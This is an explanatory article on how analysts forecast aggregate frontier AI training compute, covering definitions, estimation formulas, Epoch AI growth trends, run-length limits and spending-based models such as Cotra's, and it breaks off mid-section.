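# How aggregate frontier AI training compute is forecast

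## What is being forecast, and at which level

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence model. A language model is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by feeding the model text in small pieces called tokens, measuring how badly it predicts each next token, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. One continuous effort of this kind is a training run. Its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second (FLOP/s).

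Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train models near the largest scale of their time. Aggregate frontier training compute is the total compute these companies use for training in a given period, usually a year. Forecasters care about it because models trained on more compute have tended to perform better. Their forecasts differ widely, partly because they include different things in the total.

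### Four levels

A forecast can cover a single training run, everything one developer trains in a year, all frontier developers together, or all the AI chips in the world.

Most of the historical record covers single training runs. Much of it comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the common measure is the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system, excluding failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year is for individual runs of this kind and doesn't account for how many models companies train.

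A developer's yearly total depends on how many chips the company can use. Companies use different kinds of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same capacity. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The chips a company can use are not always the ones it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies, and Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic, so its own lab, Google DeepMind, cannot use those chips.

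Forecasting compute for the whole frontier, rather than for one developer, requires a definition of the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI tries to exclude the chips that Google and Meta use for their older businesses, such as recommending advertisements, but acknowledges that the separation is imprecise. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and including or excluding those chips may change the estimates for the two developers by around 10–25%. Epoch AI's 2024 trend analysis defined the frontier by model instead of by company, and included a model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Under that definition, one company can have several of the top ten models while another has none.

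The world's installed stock of AI compute is broader still. It exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI thinks most of it probably does not go to frontier AI.

Compute totals differ greatly between a single training run, a company and the world. For example, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates that OpenAI had about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP available in 2024. A single large pre-training run (the first and longest phase of training, on general text) used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly an eighth of that. By the end of the year, the company was using about a twentieth of the world's AI chips.

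### What the aggregate counts

Even once the list of developers is settled, "training" can mean at least three things. The narrowest definition covers only the final runs, which produced the released models. A wider one covers all training runs, including those for models that were never released. The widest is research compute, which is all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data (text that existing models write to train new ones) as well as the training runs themselves. Dean's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute gives a rough idea of how much these totals differ in FLOP.

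| What is counted | Share of the company's compute | FLOP in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One large pre-training run | about 12% | 3 × 10^26 |
| All training runs | 40% | 1 × 10^27 |
| Training runs, synthetic data, experiments and AI use in research | 65% | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Everything, including service to customers | 100% | 2.5 × 10^27 |

Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and nobody outside the company can check it. Reported spending gives it some support. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the company spent $3 billion on training compute, about $2 billion on research compute, and $1.8 billion on inference, which is running finished models for users. (The reports gave $1 billion for research, spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it.) Training is then about three fifths of research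 compute in the wide sense, nearly the same proportion as in Dean's table. Epoch AI merges training and research into a single figure of $5 billion, however, because it is not known how OpenAI separates the two.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models account for 9.6% of that $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public, they found shares of 22.6% and 12.3%. So two forecasters could agree on every chip that OpenAI rented in 2024 and still report totals about ten times apart, if one counted only final runs and the other counted all R&D compute.

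These percentages are shares of dollars, and Denain and Wu warn that shares of FLOP would differ. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging, whereas a company keeps its hardware busy in a final run. If, for illustration, final runs achieve 40% of the chips' peak speed and other research achieves 20%, then final runs that take a tenth of the spending perform about 18% of the operations. The gap between the narrowest and widest definitions would shrink from tenfold to about 5.5-fold, which is still large. The real utilisation of research workloads is not known.

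Recent disclosures show how much compute goes to serving customers more clearly than they show how the rest divides among training, research and internal use. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, but Anthropic does not disclose the split. Some of Anthropic's research compute is also technically inference, because the company increasingly has its model Claude run experiments and produce training data, according to the amended filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

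Two smaller choices also matter, namely which phases of training to count and how to date the compute. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) separately from the main figure, while Denain and Wu include post-training, the phase after pre-training in which developers shape a model's behaviour and reasoning. Dean expects post-training to take 60% of training-run compute in 2026, compared with 40% in 2024, so whether to include it matters more each year. Developers use the compute some months before they release the model, so Denain and Wu match each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, a shift that matters when compute grows severalfold a year.

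### Estimating a single run

Developers often publish neither the FLOP used in a training run nor the details needed to calculate it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe the two standard methods for estimating it.

The first counts operations. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, the calculation of how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again. Two plus four gives the rule:

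training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Forecasters can estimate a model's training compute from its parameter count and the number of training tokens. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so all its parameters count. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count again on each pass.

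*Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's database, calculates the training compute of the original Transformer model from the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. A layer-by-layer count gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens, and then by three, gives 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The short rule, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high. It overestimates because a good part of this small model's parameters are in embedding tables, which translate words into lists of numbers and need almost no arithmetic. In a large model, these tables hold a small share of the parameters, so the rule comes much closer.

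The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. By the first rule, the same compute would train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 52 trillion tokens.

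Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. It treats 30–50% as typical of large runs. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for language models. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% in pre-training for the Chinese developers' chips, which have slower connections to memory and to one another. They assumed far less for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Their text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%. As developers shift compute into reinforcement learning, a forecaster who still assumes 40% for everything will overestimate the number of operations performed.

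For recent closed models, the evidence often covers only the hardware. Epoch AI knew more about GPT-4.5's training cluster than about the FLOP used, and estimated 40,000–100,000 H100s running for 90–165 days at $1.50–3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. All three values are unlikely to be low or high at once, but the range shows how quickly modest uncertainties compound. The database's confidence labels also allow for large errors. Their 90% intervals extend by a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" entry, 10 for a "likely" one and about 31 for a "speculative" one. Epoch AI cites its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative entry.

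### From chips to a yearly total

The hardware method extends from one run to a whole company. In place of a run's chips and days it takes all the chips the company uses and all the seconds in a year, and it needs one further factor, the training share, which is the fraction of chip time that goes to training. Summed over developers, this gives the aggregate:

yearly training FLOP = sum over developers of (chips in H100e × 10^15 × utilisation × seconds in a year × training share)

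Using Dean's figures for OpenAI in 2024, an average of 250,000 H100e at 30% utilisation over a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) gives 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which Dean rounds up to 2.5 × 10^27. A training share of 40% gives about 10^27 FLOP for training. Replacing the 40% with the share used for final runs, or for all research, gives the aggregate under its other definitions.

The chip count in the formula has to be the year's average. Dean puts OpenAI's count at 460,000 by December 2024, and using that figure would overstate the year's compute by more than 80%.

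The size of a fleet in H100e can also depend on how the unit is defined. Epoch AI's estimates of chip users define the H100e by 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. An 8-bit and a 16-bit definition give the same count only for chips with the same two-to-one ratio. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic can also get more operations out of the same fleet than the factor of 10^15 implies. Measuring chips by something other than arithmetic speed makes a larger difference. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the total capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured by peak 8-bit speed, but 4.6-fold when measured by capacity to serve AI agents, which depends more on memory. Of these two measures, peak arithmetic speed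 is more relevant to training.

Growth factors along such a chain multiply. If a company's chips equal the world stock times the company's share of it, their yearly growth factor is the growth factor of the stock times that of the share. Dean projects that the stock will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold, so that company's chips would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Its training compute would grow at the same rate if it used a constant share of its chips for training, but only 1.7-fold in a year when that share halved. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who sets both growth factors 10% too high will overestimate the company's chips by 77% after three years.

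Growth combines differently across developers because the formula adds their compute together. The total's growth factor is the average of the developers' growth factors, weighted by their starting compute. If one developer doubles its compute and another, starting with a quarter as much, increases its compute sixfold, the total grows 2.8-fold.

Epoch AI has tested the multiplication on recorded training runs. For frontier models since 2018, it found that chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. These trends multiply to only about 3.6-fold a year, but many records lack one of the three figures. For the models with all three on record, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, against 4.17-fold for training compute measured directly, a difference well within the margin of error. Utilisation rose perhaps 1.1-fold a year, based on just 22 models.

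The growth rate of the largest training runs doesn't directly measure growth in aggregate compute, because part of it comes from runs getting longer. Longer runs increase the compute used to train a single model, but not the amount a fully occupied fleet can do in a year. Without run length, the other two factors in the breakdown multiply to 2.4-fold growth a year. Runs can keep getting longer for a while, but at 1.53-fold growth a year, their length would go from 90 days to a full year in a little over three years.

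### The same sum in money

A parallel identity runs through budgets:

training FLOP = spending on training × FLOP per dollar

The second factor is price-performance. An H100 rented at $2 an hour and run at 40% utilization delivers about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The 90-day run on 100,000 chips takes 216 million chip-hours, which cost $432 million at that price, and multiplying this by the FLOP per dollar gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP again. Growth rates also multiply, so dividing the growth in compute by the growth in price-performance gives the growth in spending. Dean gets from 3.4-fold growth in compute to 2.4-fold growth in spending this way. (The document puts the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar at 1.4 in one place and 1.5 in another, but only 1.4 yields 2.4.) Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and the rest to better hardware.

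Spending has to be divided by a price of the same kind. Cloud rent pays for one year's use of chips, while buying a data centre pays for several years' use at once, so dividing one by the price of the other gives a meaningless number. When spending and price match, an estimate from spending can check one from physical quantities. In its documentation, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e from the electrical power that the company disclosed, and at 1.64 million from its reported cloud spending. For the end of 2024 the estimates are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

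### Top-down and bottom-up

A forecast can use the identities in either direction. A top-down forecast starts from a total or a long-run trend, such as the world's chip stock or the share of the economy that goes to AI, and derives the parts from it. A bottom-up forecast starts from components, such as particular chips, budgets or runs, and adds them up. The terms describe the direction of inference, not the size of what is forecast. Dean's step from the world stock to one company's training run is top-down, though it ends at a single model. Denain and Wu's sum of the final runs at each company is bottom-up.

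A bottom-up sum tends to be too low because it misses compute that nobody observed, especially training runs for models that were never released. A top-down derivation covers everything in principle, but its estimate for each part includes the errors in the total and in every share used to get from the total to that part.

A forecast can also use bottom-up data to make a top-down projection. Epoch AI estimated the compute of hundreds of runs individually, from parameters, chips and dates, which is a bottom-up method. It then fitted a line through the estimates and recommended the slope as the baseline for future growth. That projection is top-down because it doesn't specify future runs, buyers or chips, and assumes that whatever drove the total in the past will continue to drive it. Dean's forecast also combines the two approaches. It estimates the world's chip stock from the output of the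 factories that package chips and make their memory, then divides that stock among companies.

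## Extending the record of past training runs: Epoch AI's growth rate

The most widely quoted growth rate for training compute comes from Epoch AI's database of AI models. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) introduced the database with 123 milestone systems and the compute used to train each one. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the database now covers more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950.

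### From a list of models to a slope

Epoch AI's staff find models through literature reviews, press releases and a weekly automated web search. They mark a model as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, has over 1,000 citations, is historically important or has many users. *Data on AI Models* sets the user threshold at a million a month and also counts models that cost more than a million dollars to develop as notable. Many entries have no compute figure. The 2024 analysis had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010.

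When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of a newer one. Epoch AI therefore compared models from 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.

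Most notable models use much less training compute than the largest models of their time. To isolate the frontier, Epoch AI keeps only models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. A model stays in the sample even after later models far surpass it, and the compute needed to enter keeps rising. GPT-3 was the largest model of 2020 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP.

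It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log10(training compute) = a + b × release date in years

The yearly growth factor is 10^b, so a slope of 0.7 means fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI uses the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. It draws a new random sample from the same models, allowing repeats, and refits the line, repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes form the 90% interval. This interval shows how much the slope depends on which models happen to be in the sample. It doesn't account for errors that many estimates share or for large models missing from the data.

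### The 2024 result

Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to May 2024 gave a different rate for each group of models.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier (running top ten) | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier, recent years only | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
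| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

(Epoch AI labels the last interval 90% in one place and 80% in another.)

Epoch AI attributes the unusually high 9.5× a year for language models to catching up. They started far smaller than the largest game-playing and image models, reached the overall frontier around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and then grew at about the same pace as the rest of the frontier. The largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each grew about fivefold a year and Meta's about sevenfold, with wide intervals. Epoch AI summarised these growth rates as 4–5× a year, before any adjustment for future bottlenecks.

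The slowdown after 2018 has no settled explanation. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers before then were using far less compute than they could have. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, so growth slowed.

### How much the choices matter

The growth rate after 2018 depends on two choices. The first is whether to include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017. They used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games, and Epoch AI excluded them as atypical. The second is whether the trend line may only change slope at the break or may also jump to a new level.

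| | Line bends | Line may also jump |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AlphaGo systems | 4.2× | 4.8× |
| With the AlphaGo systems | 3.3× | 4.4× |

Over five years, growth of 3.3× a year multiplies compute by about 390, and 4.8× a year by about 2,500. Epoch AI compares the four fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Without the AlphaGo systems, the line that only bends (4.2×) scores slightly better. With them, the line that jumps (4.4×) scores better by a clearer margin, although Epoch AI's main text quotes the 3.3×. The two best-scoring fits therefore give similar growth rates, and the outliers matter less than the 3.3× suggests. The date of the break is less certain, with Epoch AI's interval running from October 2016 to August 2019.

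Estimated growth since 2010 is between 5.15× and 5.44× a year whether the running top list has five models, twenty, or any number in between. The definition of the frontier affects the estimate more. Epoch AI's 2022 paper counted a model as large-scale if its compute was well above the average for its period, and applying that rule to the 2024 data gives 3.7× a year instead of 5.3×.

Statistics that don't isolate the frontier can vary far more from year to year. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds that the median training compute of notable models grew 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. A median depends on the mix of models in the sample, so it can stay flat while the largest runs grow if developers release more small models.

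Epoch AI also checked whether its rate would have predicted the training compute of later models. Growth of 4–5× a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4–8 × 10^25 FLOP for December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models released in those months used 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) and 5 × 10^25 FLOP (Google's Gemini Ultra). The test is weak because both models were in the data used to calculate the rate.

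A fairer version uses only what a forecaster could have known in mid-2020. The trend then was 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Extending those rates to December 2023 gives about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Gemini Ultra falls within that range, but the higher estimate is about fifteen times the lower one after only three and a half years. The estimate from the frontier trend, the natural choice for predicting the largest model, would have been more than five times too high.

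### The rate since 2020

Epoch AI's current headline growth rate covers only language models that were among the five largest at release. *Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in these models' training compute at 5× a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Another Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4–6× a year. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

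The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the rate of about 5× a year and notes that, if it continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute. Its data come from Epoch AI, so it adds no independent support. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits its own line to twelve selected models from 2012 to 2026 and gets about 3.5× a year. With so few models, the result depends heavily on which ones are included, and the first and last alone would give about 4.8× a year.

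The record since Grok 4 fits a 5× trend less well. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known run grew about 1,700-fold, or 4.3× a year. If no developer had passed Grok 4 by July 2026, the rate over the longer period would fall to 3.4×. Comparing two record-holders is cruder than fitting a line through dozens of models, but it shows how much one year without a new record can lower the rate. There may be a similar gap in the dashboard's own figures, which put the total rise in the trend since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At 5× a year, a trend that began in January 2020 would have reached that total in autumn 2025, and about 60,000-fold by November 2026. The 10,000-fold figure may be heavily rounded, or the fitted data may stop in 2025.

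Part of the pause was probably real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after GPT-5's release in 2025, reports that companies lacked the chips for much larger runs and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although the compute for developing it was probably higher, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced one around the end of 2025, at least a year earlier. His estimate covers only pre-training, so a model with a long reinforcement-learning phase could reach the same total sooner.

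It is too early to tell from the data alone whether the trend has slowed. Epoch AI fitted a line to notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 and got growth of 4.4× a year, but with only about two years of data, the 90% interval ran from 1.5× to 11.8×.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in frontier runs since 2018 also gives the share that each component contributed.

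| Component | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The share for the number of chips, for example, is the logarithm of 1.69 divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The split changes somewhat with the sample. According to Epoch AI, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth when the sample is the five largest models instead of the ten largest. Starting the sample in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year.

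Extrapolating a single trend line assumes that all three components can keep growing together. Longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth and have the clearest limit.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer that trains for too long falls behind a rival that starts later with better chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a calculation. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget must finish by time T, buys its chips at time S and trains from then on. If the performance available per dollar grows exponentially at rate g, the compute per dollar by the deadline is

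H0 × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H0 is the performance per dollar at time zero. Waiting makes the chips better but leaves less time to use them. The product is largest when the run lasts exactly 1/g years. With their estimate of g = 0.281 for hardware, the best length is 3.6 years.

Algorithms also improve and budgets grow while the developer waits, and both add to g. Better algorithms added an estimated 0.54, which cuts the best run length to 1.2 years. Growing budgets added an estimated 1.03 more, which cuts it to 6.5 months. Rising budgets matter less if the developer can add chips in the middle of a run, because it then has no reason to wait for a larger budget. A case added in May 2026 allows for this but assumes that the developer fixes its algorithms at the start, and it gives a best length of 10.2 months.

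The model assumes that progress is smooth and that developers buy their chips. Sevilla and colleagues expect uncertainty about progress to shorten runs, because developers won't want to tie up money for long. Renting also favours shorter runs, since a developer can wait and then rent more chips for less time. The least certain input is algorithmic progress, which Sevilla and colleagues took from a study of image recognition. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer figures, including threefold algorithmic progress a year, and got a limit on run length of 8.6 months (interval 6.1–14.2 months). Frontier language-model runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year, so Epoch AI expected them to reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

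Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* sets the limit on training runs at one year. The actual compute of 42 frontier language models released since 2020 grew 4.8× a year (90% interval 4.1–5.6×), while the compute their hardware could have delivered in exactly a year grew only 3.2× a year (2.3–4.3×). Epoch AI estimated the hardware's yearly compute from the 19 models with a known run length, dividing each one's compute by its length in seconds and multiplying by the number of seconds in a year.

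The first line starts below the second because the runs lasted less than a year, and the gap narrows as runs get longer. The lines meet around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. By then a typical frontier run would last a full year, and further growth would have to come from hardware alone. If developers were willing to train for three years, the lines would meet in 2031.

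The interval of under three years looks too narrow. The same page also uses the trend in run length to estimate directly when runs will last a year, and gets 2029 with an interval from 2026 to 2036. The second line is fitted to only 19 models, and they are more scattered around it than the full set is around the first.

It's also unclear how fast compute would grow after the lines meet. It would grow 3.2× a year if it followed the second line, but Epoch AI says that the computing power used for frontier runs grows about 2.4× a year, in line with the breakdown above. Over three years, 4.8× growth a year multiplies compute by 111, 3.2× by 33 and 2.4× by 14. The 2.4× rate is also close to the growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which was 2.3× a year. Hardware for the largest runs can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

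The limit on run length matters much less for a forecast of aggregate compute, since a fully occupied fleet does the same work however long each run lasts. But slower construction would affect both the largest run and the total. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers once needed only to rent a few chips, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands, and now have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. Each step lengthens the time between planning a model and deploying it. A trend line fitted to the years when waits were short does not account for these longer delays.

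### Missing data on the newest models

The slope depends heavily on the newest models, and developers disclose little about them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models, and that developers have not directly reported the training compute of recent American models. According to the report's chapter on responsible AI, developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates their disclosures, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, with compute among the major gaps.

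Missing models tend to flatten the trend line. If Epoch AI has no estimate for one of the ten largest models, a smaller one takes its place in the sample. If Epoch AI guesses the missing figure, the error can be large, as its wide range for GPT-4 shows. Independent errors partly cancel out across many models, but not errors that come from using the same assumption about chips or run lengths in every recent estimate. If the end of a six-year trend line is three times too low, true growth of 5× a year appears as 4.2×.

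Outsiders often fill the gap with estimates based on hardware. For example, a comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 probably used 10–25 times as much pre-training compute as the original GPT-4, because clusters of 100,000 H100s could supply about that much. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that is 2–5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate may be right, but it is based on what the chips could do rather than on how the developers used them. The more the record relies on such estimates, the less useful it is as an independent check on forecasts that start from chip counts.

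### The largest run and the total

Even a complete record of the largest runs would not show how aggregate compute grows. In the following invented example, three developers each train one model a year. In the second year, either the two smaller developers catch up or the largest one pulls further ahead. Compute is in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, others catch up | Year 2, leader pulls ahead |
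|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Developer B | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Developer C | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Largest run | 10 | 20 (2×) | 50 (5×) |
| Total | 16 | 56 (3.5×) | 64 (4×) |

The largest run grows 2× in one case and 5× in the other, but the total grows by nearly the same factor in both. A forecaster who assumed the total grows as fast as the largest run would predict 32 in the first case, just over half the true figure, and 80 in the second, 25% too high.

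The total can also grow while the largest run stays the same size. If developer A spent the second year on four 10-unit runs instead of one, its training compute would quadruple, but no run would set a record. Using the ten largest models instead of the single largest doesn't solve this, because the regression measures how large those models are, not how many similar ones developers train each year.

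Total training compute can outgrow the largest run indefinitely, but the largest run cannot keep outgrowing the total, because it is part of it. By Dean's figures, one large pre-training run used about 30% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024. If such runs grew 5× a year while the company's training compute grew 3.4× a year (the rate Dean projects for the leading company's chips), a single run would use all of that compute after about three years.

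## Deriving compute from spending and the size of the economy: Cotra's model and its successors

Economic models forecast how much money developers will spend and how much computation a dollar will buy, then multiply the two. Unlike a line fitted to past training runs, this method takes into account whether developers can pay for future ones. If compute grows severalfold a year and the price of computation falls more slowly, the largest run eventually costs more than a whole country produces.

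### A trend nobody could afford

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for chips, it would have grown sevenfold. Epoch AI later measured growth of 4–5× a year.

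Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attached prices and dates to the argument. Their unit was the petaFLOPS-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A Google TPU v3 running at its advertised top speed needed about 57 hours and $450 of cloud rent to do that much. GPT-3's 3,600 petaFLOPS-days would then have cost about $1.65 million. (Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million more realistic, but used low prices so as not to exaggerate the problem.)

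OpenAI's trend implied a training run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, by the end of 2021. After that, the cost would double every 3.4 months.

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
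| October 2024 | about $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, at 2.2% of GDP |
| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | The entire US GDP |

Cheaper computation barely changes the date when the cost would pass US GDP. That date would be November 2026 if FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, and May 2027 if it doubled every two. Even in the second case, a dollar buys only 1.4 times as much compute each year while the compute used for the run grows 11.5-fold, so the cost still rises about eightfold a year.

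Lohn and Musser also compared the trend with the supply of chips. They estimated that data centres received roughly 35 million AI chips each year, and that by the end of 2025 a single model would need all of those chips for three years. The supply estimate assumes that data centres took 37% of Nvidia's chips, the same as their share of its revenue. That share of chips is surely too high, because a data-centre chip costs far more than a gaming card. But the trend is so steep that a supply ten times smaller would run out only about 11 months sooner.

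Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. It had probably already broken when they wrote. According to the forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2–1.5 billion. Gemini Ultra, the largest model of December 2023, still used less compute than the trend projected for the end of 2021. For July 2025, the trend projected 5 × 10^29 FLOP, about a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

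This kind of calculation can show that a growth rate is unsustainable, but not what rate will replace it. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on better algorithms than on larger runs, yet the largest runs kept growing 4–5× a year. The same argument applies to this slower trend, though it would take longer to reach the limit. According to Fortune (2024), compute governance researcher Lennart Heim warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s.

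### Cotra's spending model

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, proposed a replacement in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. One half of the report estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with brains and evolution. The other half estimates when a developer could afford that much compute, by forecasting the size of the largest training run from its cost and the FLOP a dollar buys.

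The cost starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years. It cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which grows 3% a year. In the 2020 version, FLOP per dollar starts at 4 × 10^17 in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years, up to a maximum of 10^24.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives Cotra's reasons for the spending path. The $1 billion figure was consistent with the growth reported in OpenAI's 2018 analysis and with the resources of companies such as Google. Cotra thought several companies would spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little at first.

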